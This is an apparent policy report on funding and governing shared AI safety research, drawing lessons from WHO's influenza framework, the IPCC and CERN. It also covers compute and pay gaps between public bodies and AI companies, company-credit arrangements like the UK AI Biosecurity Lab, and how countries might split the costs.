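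WHO had no grant to withdraw from Indonesia, so its members negotiated for four years and in 2011 unanimously adopted the *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. Countries agree to promptly share influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Manufacturers of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that use the network pay WHO an annual cash contribution towards pandemic preparedness and response. A company that wants the virus material also signs a contract with WHO, in which it may promise, for instance, to donate a share of its vaccine output in a pandemic or to reserve that share for WHO at an affordable price.

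According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, the contributions had reached $350 million by the framework's fifteenth year, an average of about $23 million a year. The money has supported work in 86 countries. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, which secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

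WHO has already received cash from the companies, but they have only promised the vaccines. The last influenza pandemic was in 2009, before the framework existed, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. A government might ban a factory on its territory from exporting vaccine while its own citizens still needed it, whatever the company had signed. Even so, countries that once sent viruses without getting anything in return now have a legal claim to part of what companies make from them.

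### The unfinished agreement on other pathogens

In *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health. She runs it, so she has an interest in praising it, but the attempt to extend the same trade to other diseases suggests she is right that it is the only one.

The framework did not cover the coronavirus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement but left the terms for sharing pathogens and the products made from them to an annex. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Negotiators missed the first deadline, the assembly of May 2026, and asked for up to another year.

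WHO member states disagree mainly about genetic sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to them. Developing countries would then have to share their sequences with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. The scientific argument for anonymity is that registration slows down researchers, who have been able to download sequences from public databases without it for decades. But WHO's influenza agreement works because companies have to get the virus from the network, which can make them sign for it. Companies can now design some vaccines from a sequence alone, and if they can download it anonymously, WHO does not know whom to ask for payment.

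Several more basic points were still open in September 2026. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that delegates were discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and whether to exclude influenza. They had also not settled which laboratories and databases would take part. After another round in November, they reaffirmed their aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

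### How the IPCC writes its reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research on climate change, judges how firm the findings are and reports to governments. Two UN bodies, the Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, established it in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. It has nothing to trade and gives no research grants. The UN Scientific Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* do similar work for AI.

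A full set of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. The IPCC says the current cycle, its seventh, began in July 2023 and is due to end with a synthesis report in the second half of 2029. Three working groups write the main reports, one on the physical science of climate change, one on its impacts and how societies can adapt, and one on how to limit it.

Governments first agree on an outline for each report. Governments, observer organisations and members of the IPCC's bureau then nominate experts to serve as volunteer authors. The bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, selects from the nominees and tries to balance regions as well as expertise. It has appointed 664 authors for the seventh assessment, more than half of them from developing countries, according to a draft record of the IPCC's Lima session (IPCC, 2026).

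According to *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), the authors then write their drafts without government officials in the room. Other experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment once more before the final session. Each report contains long chapters, a technical summary and a much shorter summary for policymakers. Governments treat these parts differently. They accept the chapters as a whole, without discussing them line by line. Accepting the chapters means agreeing that they give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject (IPCC, 2024). Afterwards the authors may change the chapters only to correct small errors or to make them consistent with the summary.

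Every delegation must consent to every sentence of the summary for policymakers. Delegates propose changes, and the authors tell them whether the new wording still fits the chapters. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), a reporting service that observes these meetings, covered the approval of the last synthesis report in Switzerland in March 2023. Although the authors had taken much of the draft word for word from reports that governments had already approved, delegates still went through it line by line. They began evening sessions on the Tuesday and were working until two in the morning by the Thursday.

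Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the IPCC's annual budget at about $9 million, less than 1 per cent of what CERN spends. This excludes the authors' time, which they or their employers pay for. If each of the 664 authors gave 300 hours, they would contribute almost 200,000 hours. Governments' payments are voluntary, and the IPCC's trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30 per cent in recent years, partly because the United States stopped contributing. By the time of the Bonn climate talks in 2026, the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of that year's approved budget, according to PINA (2026), a Pacific news service. The shortage mainly affects poorer countries, because the fund pays for their scientists and officials to take part.

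The IPCC can operate on $9 million a year because it does no research. Other organisations run the satellites, weather stations and supercomputers and publish their findings. National weather services have exchanged observations since the nineteenth century because forecasters need to know the weather in neighbouring countries. In the more recent Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research centres in many countries run the same experiments, such as a given rise in carbon dioxide, on their own climate models and put the output online in a common format. IPCC authors can then see where dozens of models agree. The IPCC's budget could not have paid for this work, and without it the authors would have had much less to assess.

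### Does government approval weaken the findings?

Critics say governments use the approval session to remove what they dislike. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concludes from the observers' account of the March 2023 session that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes news reports that delegates from countries producing fossil fuels and meat obtained changes that contradicted the scientific evidence.

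The authors have some protection against this. Fielder Cook (2023) notes that they may refuse a change that would violate the integrity of their research, though she also believes that the summary downplays the risks. This can happen despite the veto because a delegation that cannot insert a false sentence may still get a true one deleted or made vaguer, which leaves the summary accurate but less informative. The reports of outright contradictions are more serious, because the authors' veto should have prevented them. Anyone can check for a contradiction by comparing the summary with the chapters, which governments do not rewrite, but few ministers read the chapters.

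Governments also have influence well before the final session. *Politics of Approval*, a study of these negotiations, traces this influence to the election of the bureau and the approval of the outline, which determines what the authors will write about. If governments lost the right to approve the summary, they would still have these ways to shape it.

The main defence of approval is that it commits governments to the findings. De Pryck and Hulme write that it makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the summary's content. A government whose own delegates agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists when treaty negotiations begin. The effect on policy is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the same negotiations with an unapproved report. Accepting governments' arguments in exchange for their commitment seems reasonable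 as long as the arguments are about wording and the report still comes out on time.

That last condition is now in doubt. Governments have repeatedly failed to agree on when the three main reports of the current cycle should appear, which Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) called unprecedented. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want them by 2028, in time for the next review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. According to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this, saying that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and allow wider participation. Some of these reasons are probably sincere. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario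 de trabajo* (2026) reports that Kenya, with China's support, asked for more time and resources so that scientists from developing countries could take part. Oil-exporting countries may also prefer that the reports miss the 2028 review.

On 4 December 2026 the IPCC's members agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC works by consensus, which commits governments to its findings but also lets a few governments delay the next findings.

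### What made the holders of data share it

Grant conditions produced results fastest. The NIH's genome centre wrote the Bermuda rule into its grants about six weeks after the meeting, and laboratories that depended on those grants had little choice but to comply. Such conditions don't bind anyone who has other funding. Celera had investors, so the NIH and the Wellcome Trust could not tell it when to publish. Public funders could set similar conditions for university research on AI, but they would have little influence over a company that pays for its own models.

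Bargaining can persuade holders of data or samples to share them even if they don't need grants. Indonesia was free to keep its viruses, but it had a reason to share them once manufacturers owed something in return. However, bargaining is slow, and it works only while each side can withhold what the other wants. Countries could withhold virus samples more easily than they can withhold genetic sequences, which anyone can copy. The terms must also be enforceable, which is why negotiators are still arguing about contracts and anonymous users.

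Climate scientists publish because their careers depend on it, and weather services share observations because each needs the others' data. The IPCC did not have to pressure or pay the scientists to publish, which keeps the cost of joint assessment low. But these practices took generations to develop, and they cover only work that people already want to publish. A panel modelled on the IPCC would therefore have little published research to assess on AI models that companies study only in private.

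## The gap in computing, pay and staff between public research and AI companies

Universities and public institutes could study advanced AI themselves instead of waiting for companies to publish, but companies have far more computing power and can pay staff far more. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, planned to invest a combined total of up to $828 billion in data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026. Amazon alone expected to spend $220 billion.

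*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the first four companies' total planned spending at $720 billion to $740 billion. It estimates that they spent more than $210 billion from July to September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports $207 billion for the same quarter. Some of this spending has little to do with AI research, since Amazon also builds warehouses and many of the chips are used to serve paying customers. At $210 billion a quarter, the four companies still spend more in a day than CERN spends in a year.

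Public bodies that study AI risks have tiny budgets compared with those of AI companies. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts government backing for the UK AI Security Institute at £360 million, and funding for its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at about $10 million for 2026. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that in October the UK announced another £120 million for its institute, though the article prints the sums in euros, evidently by mistake. Comparing these budgets with what the companies spend on safety research would be fairer, but companies rarely publish that figure.

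### Who owns the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To be included, a system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI and have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system of its time. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the systems' total performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. The true private share may well be higher, since companies disclose less than governments do.

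xAI's Colossus was the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households. El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22 per cent of its performance and cost $600 million. That makes El Capitan look like the better bargain, but Pilz and colleagues had to estimate the cost of Colossus, and they note that public buyers often get larger discounts. El Capitan also belongs to an American nuclear weapons laboratory, so few outside researchers can use it.

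The performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, and that of the leading public ones by a factor of 1.9. If both rates had continued, the best public system would have fallen from 22 per cent of the best company system's performance in March 2025 to about 12 per cent by the end of 2026.

Researchers in Europe have better access to two other machines. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, has no comparable machine and instead gives researchers time on systems that federal agencies and companies already run. The EU plans to build up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which would be much closer to company scale. However, it plans to build them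 in partnership with private investors, who will presumably want paying customers to use much of their capacity.

### How long a public machine would need to train a frontier model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps statistics on AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. How long another machine would take to do the same work depends on how many chips it has, their theoretical speed and how much of that speed they reach. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Pilz and colleagues assume that chips reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed on average.

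Colossus had a theoretical speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 10¹⁵ for each of its 200,000 chips. JUPITER's chips belong to the same Nvidia generation and are about as fast. If JUPITER did nothing else, it would perform

24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

and would therefore need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

The same sum gives more than seven years for Isambard-AI.

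| System | Chips | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus (xAI), March 2025 | 200,000 | 72 days |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 145 days |
| El Capitan (US government) | Equivalent to about 44,000 | 11 months |
| JUPITER (Germany) | About 24,000 | 20 months |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | 7.3 years |

The table assumes the same speed per chip for every system, but a gigafactory would have newer chips and finish sooner. JUPITER's time could fall from 20 months to 10 at best if the developer used 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take these chips about half as long to process. If the chips reached only 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, JUPITER would need 26 months. Epoch AI's figure is an estimate, because xAI has not published the total.

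No public computing centre would give one project exclusive use of its machine for 20 months. JUPITER also serves climate scientists, physicists and many others, and a team with 5 per cent of its capacity would need 33 years to complete the training run. Renting chips is not a practical alternative either, because the run takes about 350 million chip-hours and would cost about $700 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. These estimates exclude the experiments a developer does before the final run. Companies have the capacity for these experiments because, according to Pilz and colleagues, their largest systems have consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

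Public machines have trained large models before. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations developed the language model BLOOM in the BigScience workshop. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated the project, and the French government subsidised its time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM has 176 billion weights and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these two numbers, which gives about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. JUPITER could do that much computation in half a day. Public computing has improved greatly since BLOOM came out in 2022, but training Grok 4 took more than 1,000 times as much compute.

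### What academics can use

Most academics never get a whole supercomputer, or even a large part of one. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources 3 out of 5 or lower, and only a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100, the chip that made up most of Colossus. Some waited days for a turn, especially before deadlines. The sample is small, and people unhappy with their equipment may have been more willing to answer.

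Khandelwal and colleagues also found that academics can do more with a few chips than many assume. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion weights, trained it on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that four newer chips with better settings could train it in 18 days, using 72 chip-days instead of 192.

Universities can rent chips from cloud companies, so the share of chips they own understates the computing they can use. But Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics, who then have to work with smaller models. They also cite a finding that academic institutions produced about 65 per cent of large-scale machine learning models in 2012 and 10 per cent in 2023.

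AI researchers may want skilled people more than they want chips. Musser and colleagues surveyed more than 400 of them for *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. More of them named talent than computing as important to the success of their projects, and more would have spent extra money on people than on computing. The survey may understate the need for computing, because it predates most of the recent growth in training runs and because researchers tend to choose projects that fit the machines they have. Someone who gave up on large models years ago might not report a shortage of chips.

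### Pay and the movement of researchers

Government pay scales make it hard to hire the people this work needs. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000, including a special allowance for technical skills, which is generous for the British civil service. The top of the general pay scale for US federal employees was $195,200 (about £145,000). Anthropic advertised some research posts in the United States that year at around $300,000 to $560,000, excluding shares in the company.

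A few people at AI companies receive far more than ordinary salaries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival's offers look excessive, and Meta disputed his account. Even if he was right, such offers are rare, so ordinary company salaries matter more to a public institute that wants to hire dozens of engineers.

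*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to about 70 per cent in 2020, and that companies' hiring of AI professors had grown about eightfold since 2006. These figures suggest that a public institute would have to compete with companies for most of the people it wants to hire, and that some would choose a company for its computing resources even if the pay were equal. Universities don't necessarily have fewer AI researchers than before, because the number of PhDs has also grown.

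Universities make the problem worse by undervaluing some of the staff they need. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) names unequal infrastructure as one of four barriers to the use of AI in science, and argues that the causes are largely social. Hiring and tenure committees give little credit for building datasets or maintaining shared tools, although these often stay useful for much longer than a new model. A shared research facility would depend on this work. It could offer permanent posts to engineers who publish few papers, which would cost much less than matching company salaries.

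Some people leave AI companies for public institutes. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK institute. He and others accepted lower pay, presumably because they cared about the work and had some freedom in how they did it. Companies also recruit from government. Reid notes that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Movement in both directions spreads knowledge that public institutes need, but it can also make officials reluctant to offend a future employer.

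### How much computing safety research needs

Few safety researchers want to train a model like Grok 4, so it may not matter much that they can't. How much it matters depends on the type of study.

Many studies, such as tests of how persuasive a model is or whether an agent stays within its instructions, need only the model's outputs. Running both versions of ScopeBench's 30 security tasks 50 times each, at a million tokens per run, would take three billion tokens and cost $15,000 at an assumed average price of $5 per million. A university can afford that, but the cost rises quickly with more models and longer tasks.

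Studies of a model's internal activity need enough chips to hold its weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 13 chips, and a team would probably use 16 to leave room for the calculations. The team could then look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test, or alter its activity and see how its behaviour changes. Retraining all the weights would take about 200 chips, because the usual method stores about 16 bytes for each weight. Researchers can often avoid this by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Many university departments lack the computing power for studies of this type, but a national machine could easily run them.

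Repeated training is more demanding. To test whether removing certain biology texts from the training data makes a model less dangerous, researchers have to train one model with the texts and one without, then repeat the comparison with different random starting points and probably with several versions of the filter. Twenty runs of a model with 8 billion weights, each on a trillion tokens, would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. A team with 100 chips would need about nine months, and a team using a tenth of Isambard-AI would need about seven weeks.

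These figures mostly support the objection that safety research seldom needs a frontier training run. The most important shortage is of access to a few hundred to a few thousand chips for weeks at a time, which existing public machines could supply if their owners set aside the hours. Doing so would help researchers sooner than building a new machine, and would cost much less.

The objection is weaker for behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. A filter that works on a model with 8 billion weights might fail on one a hundred times larger, perhaps because the larger model can infer the missing facts from the rest of its training data. Researchers can train models of several sizes and extrapolate, but they cannot be sure the trend continues. A company can test the same filter at full scale, but public researchers would have to rely on the company's account of the result. Nobody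 knows how many safety findings change with scale, so it is hard to say how much a public frontier training run would be worth. The largest runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a public machine that could handle one would quickly fall behind.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab and research paid for in company credits

Public bodies can get around some of these shortages by accepting computing and model access from the companies, as NAIRR did from the start. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits to the NAIRR pilot, and Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software. In October 2026 the UK government announced a much larger arrangement when it set up the AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab is part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative, according to WAM's *UK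 to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

The government is paying £100 million towards the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in kind. According to the government's announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" access to its models, but the announcement gives no monetary value for this.

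The lab can spend OpenAI's credits on OpenAI's models and, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, on the company's computing infrastructure, but it cannot use them to pay a biologist or buy laboratory equipment. Like the components that ITER's members supply, credits are also hard to value. A company presumably counts them at the price customers pay, although running the models costs it less. If, for illustration, the cost were 40 per cent of the price, £200 million in credits would cost the two companies £80 million. The lab would still save the full £200 million if it would otherwise have bought the same services at that price.

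The arrangement has clear advantages for the lab. Its staff can start work without waiting for a data centre to be built, and they don't have to replace outdated chips. They may also get access to models that the lab could not simply buy. OpenAI's credits come with access to a model built for life sciences research, through a programme for what *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* calls "trusted developers". AI companies restrict some biological uses of their models because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon, so a defensive laboratory may need this permission. The credits also leave more of the public money for staff. At a total cost of £200,000 per person per year, £100 million would pay for 100 researchers for five years.

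The main objection to company support is the control it gives the companies. OpenAI decides who counts as a trusted developer, and both companies decide which models to offer and when to retire them. If the lab builds its software around one company's model, switching to another will take time and money. Free credits may also draw researchers towards questions that these models can help with, even when a laboratory experiment or a smaller specialised model would work better. The lab might also have to send sensitive information about biological threats through a company's systems, unless its contracts provide for a separate installation.

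Researchers who depend on a company may also be slower to criticise it. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of drug and medical device studies, found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than others. The comparison is imperfect because those companies were paying for research on their own products. The Biosecurity Lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks and develop countermeasures, which don't require it to judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safe. The conflict of interest would be much more serious if the AI Security Institute used a company's credits to test that company's models.

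A company under pressure to cut costs could also see free research access as an easy saving. Four of the five companies with the largest investment plans spent more on buildings, equipment and other capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five, but they also depend on investors. According to Business Standard, Anthropic published its prospectus for a stock market listing in the same week that investors were marking down the largest technology companies over their AI spending. The government's announcement gives no end date for the credits and no plan for what the lab would do if a company withdrew.

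The UK was probably right to accept the credits for this lab, because public money can cover the staff and there are two main suppliers. If one supplier left, the lab would lose up to a third of its announced resources and some of its software, but it could keep its researchers and continue with the other company's models. An institute that tests frontier models cannot switch companies in this way. For example, only xAI can provide access to an unreleased version of Grok. Such an institute would need enough public money for its own staff and computing, and testing rights that a company could not withdraw after a bad result.

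## How countries would divide the cost

An institute that tests frontier models for many countries would need money from many of them, and each would have a reason to let the others pay. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* notes that an open letter on AI, signed by executives and co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others, calls for guardrails "without saying who pays for them".

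### Why each country would rather let others pay

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and the provider cannot keep anyone from using it. A published method for testing AI agents is an example. Kenya can use it without leaving less for Norway, whether or not either country helped pay for it. Benefiting from a public good without contributing to its cost is called free riding. Scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called for AI safety as a whole to be recognized as a global public good, in a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

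Suppose ten countries could pay for shared testing, and each euro spent is worth €0.30 to every one of them, perhaps because their regulators no longer have to run the same tests. One euro then produces €3.00 of benefit for the group. The country that spent it gets back only €0.30, so it is €0.70 worse off. If k countries each pay one euro,

net gain of a country that pays = 0.30k − 1

net gain of a country that does not pay = 0.30k

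| Countries that pay | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €2.00 | – |
| 9 | €1.70 | €2.70 |
| 4 | €0.20 | €1.20 |
| 3 | −€0.10 | €0.90 |
| 1 | −€0.70 | €0.30 |
| 0 | – | €0 |

Whatever the others do, a country is €0.70 better off if it keeps its euro. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and each misses a gain of €2.00.

Four countries could still gain from funding the institute without the other six. If one of the four left, the remaining three would lose money and would probably stop, so each has a reason to stay. A group of ten is harder to keep together. If one member left, the other nine would still gain €1.70 each by continuing, so a threat to close the institute would not be credible. CERN's founders dealt with part of this problem by requiring a minimum number of ratifications and barring withdrawal for the first seven years.

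Real countries also differ in how much they benefit. If one large country valued each euro of testing at €1.20 and the other nine valued it at €0.20, the total would still be €3.00, but the large country would now pay even if nobody else did. Nobody has measured what AI testing is worth to a country, so a government that wants to pay less can always claim that it benefits less.

### What the remedies cost

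A treaty can set compulsory membership fees, as CERN's does based on national income. The fees keep members from paying less than they agreed to, but a country can still read the published results without joining or paying. Such a treaty also takes time to set up, because national parliaments usually have to ratify it, and poor countries that cannot afford the fee are shut out.

The institute could give countries a reason to join by reserving its results for members. In the example, a country that stayed out while nine others paid would then get nothing instead of €2.70, so it would do better to join and gain €2.00. However, any country that still stayed out would miss a benefit that the institute could have provided at no extra cost. If only six countries joined and spent €6 in total, the other four would each miss €1.80.

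Giving members the results early might be enough to persuade countries to join. With nine countries paying, the tenth prefers to join as long as each euro spent produces results worth less than about €0.22 to an outsider. The institute could therefore publish everything, provided that outsiders received it late enough to lose just over a quarter of its value. But delaying some findings is dangerous. If a test shows that an agent can break into a common type of server, criminals could attack servers in a non-member country before that country sees the finding, and use them to reach the members' networks.

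It seems safer to publish findings about hazards immediately and reserve benefits such as votes, jobs and machine time for members. Machine time is easy to reserve and is not a public good, because two teams cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. CERN similarly publishes its results but gives only its members a vote in the Council.

Fair return makes paying more attractive by sending the money back to the contributor's own firms. The European Space Agency, for instance, places contracts in each country roughly in proportion to what that country pays. Governments tend to count the whole contract as a gain, even though most of the engineers would have found other work. If the real gain in profits and skills were €0.20 per euro, the payer's return in the example would rise from €0.30 to €0.50, still less than the euro it paid. If choosing suppliers by nationality raised prices by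 20 per cent, each euro would buy a sixth less testing, and the group's benefit would fall from €3.00 to €2.50.

The loss could be much greater for a large AI training centre. In *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues expect EU governments to want machines in every participating country. They argue that this would be unacceptably inefficient, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data at high speed, and would allow five sites at most. They also criticise an existing project in which 16 EU states train language models in their own languages on a total budget of less than €100 million, or about €6 million each.

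Testing is much easier to divide. One laboratory can test how a model behaves in Polish while another tests whether it stays within its permissions on a computer network, and the two don't need a fast connection between them. A network of testing laboratories could therefore let each member do some of the work at home without losing much.

### Who has the computing and who pays for testing

The country with the most money to contribute to a shared machine may need it least. The UN Scientific Panel's first assessment, *Preliminary Report* (2026), estimates that the United States controls around three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026). In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, gives the same two figures and adds about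 5 per cent for the EU, without naming a source.

The American and Chinese figures match the dataset of Pilz and colleagues and probably come from it. In March 2025 that dataset put the United States at about 75 per cent of total performance and China at 15 per cent. It is far from complete, and the shares may have changed since. If Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, the dataset understates China's share. But the United States leads by so much that it would still rank first after correcting a moderate error.

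Miailhe concludes that middle powers, countries with some influence but not enough computing power to build rival frontier models, should pool their budgets, research institutions and computers. He expects this to give them leverage and a stronger case for taking part in verification. They would be paying partly for influence over American and Chinese companies, while the United States already has influence over its own companies.

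National spending on AI safety institutes is almost unrelated to these shares of computing. The UK institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025, or about £1 per resident. Its US counterpart has $10 million for 2026, or 3 cents per resident. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about 24 Canadian cents per resident each year, and Australia announced A$29.9 million to set one up. These budgets are not strictly comparable, since an institute may also use staff or computing that another agency pays for. Even so, the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing, appears to spend about a ninth as much on its institute as the UK does.

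Britain's spending suggests the simple example is too pessimistic. A government may pay for testing alone if it values early access to models, its own expertise and a say in international standards. Other countries then have even less reason to contribute, because they can wait for Britain to publish its results.

### Dividing €31.5 billion

Juijn and colleagues want the EU to build a laboratory that could train its own frontier models and make them trustworthy. They put its cost at €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years, and itemise €31.5 billion of that.

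| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | 28 per cent extra within racks, 15 per cent between racks | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
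| Other operations | – | €1 billion |

Two of the items don't quite match the assumptions, which imply about €5.6 billion for the connections and €0.9 billion for energy. The two errors cancel almost exactly, so the total is still correct if the prices are correct.

The total comes to €10.5 billion a year, seven times the amount CERN spent in 2025 (about €1.5 billion). The four American companies with the largest investment plans spend €10.5 billion in five or six days.

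The table below shows how each of three possible groups would divide the annual €10.5 billion. The first is CERN's 25 members, using their 2026 shares of CERN's budget. The second is the EU, and the third is the EU with the UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea. Shares in these last two groups are based on each country's gross domestic product in 2024, a rougher measure than the one CERN uses.

| Country | CERN's members | EU only | EU and four others |
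|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €2.1 billion | €2.5 billion | €1.6 billion |
| UK | €1.6 billion | – | €1.2 billion |
| France | €1.4 billion | €1.7 billion | €1.1 billion |
| Italy | €1.0 billion | €1.3 billion | €0.8 billion |
| Japan | – | – | €1.4 billion |
| Canada | – | – | €0.8 billion |
| South Korea | – | – | €0.6 billion |
| Estonia | €18 million | €23 million | €14 million |

In the first group, every country would pay about eight times what it now pays CERN. If Germany refused to join, the others' bills would rise by a quarter, and France would owe €1.7 billion instead of €1.4 billion. Some might then leave. In a larger group, Germany's share would be smaller, so its refusal would raise the others' bills by less, but there would be more governments to persuade.

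The bills would also continue after the third year. Keeping the buildings but replacing the chips and their connections every four years would cost almost €7 billion a year at the same prices. That would only maintain the laboratory's original size, while the leading companies kept expanding. Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips as the number needed to compete with those companies by 2026, so a laboratory approved now would need more.

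Taking the money from the EU's existing budget would be very difficult. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, has a little over €95 billion for seven years, or less than €14 billion a year to cover all fields of science. Juijn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to move enough money from the rest of the budget or to raise it quickly through new EU revenues. They prefer joint borrowing, which the EU used to raise a much larger sum during the pandemic, or a pool of public and private money.

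Joint borrowing and private investment would both push the laboratory towards selling things. Juijn and colleagues say that joint borrowing requires an institute designed to pay for itself, and private investors will also expect a return. A laboratory that has to earn money is likely to keep its best models and methods for paying customers. This would reduce free riding but remove much of the public good that governments were supposed to be paying for.

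Juijn and colleagues answer the objection that the project is too large by arguing that a small one would be riskier, because customers choose the best model and an inferior one might earn almost nothing. If the laboratory failed, governments could rent out its machines. The argument is reasonable for a laboratory that would sell frontier models, although the rental income would fall each year as the chips aged. It doesn't apply to a body that only tests models and studies their safety, because its tests are useful even if it never trains a competitive model.

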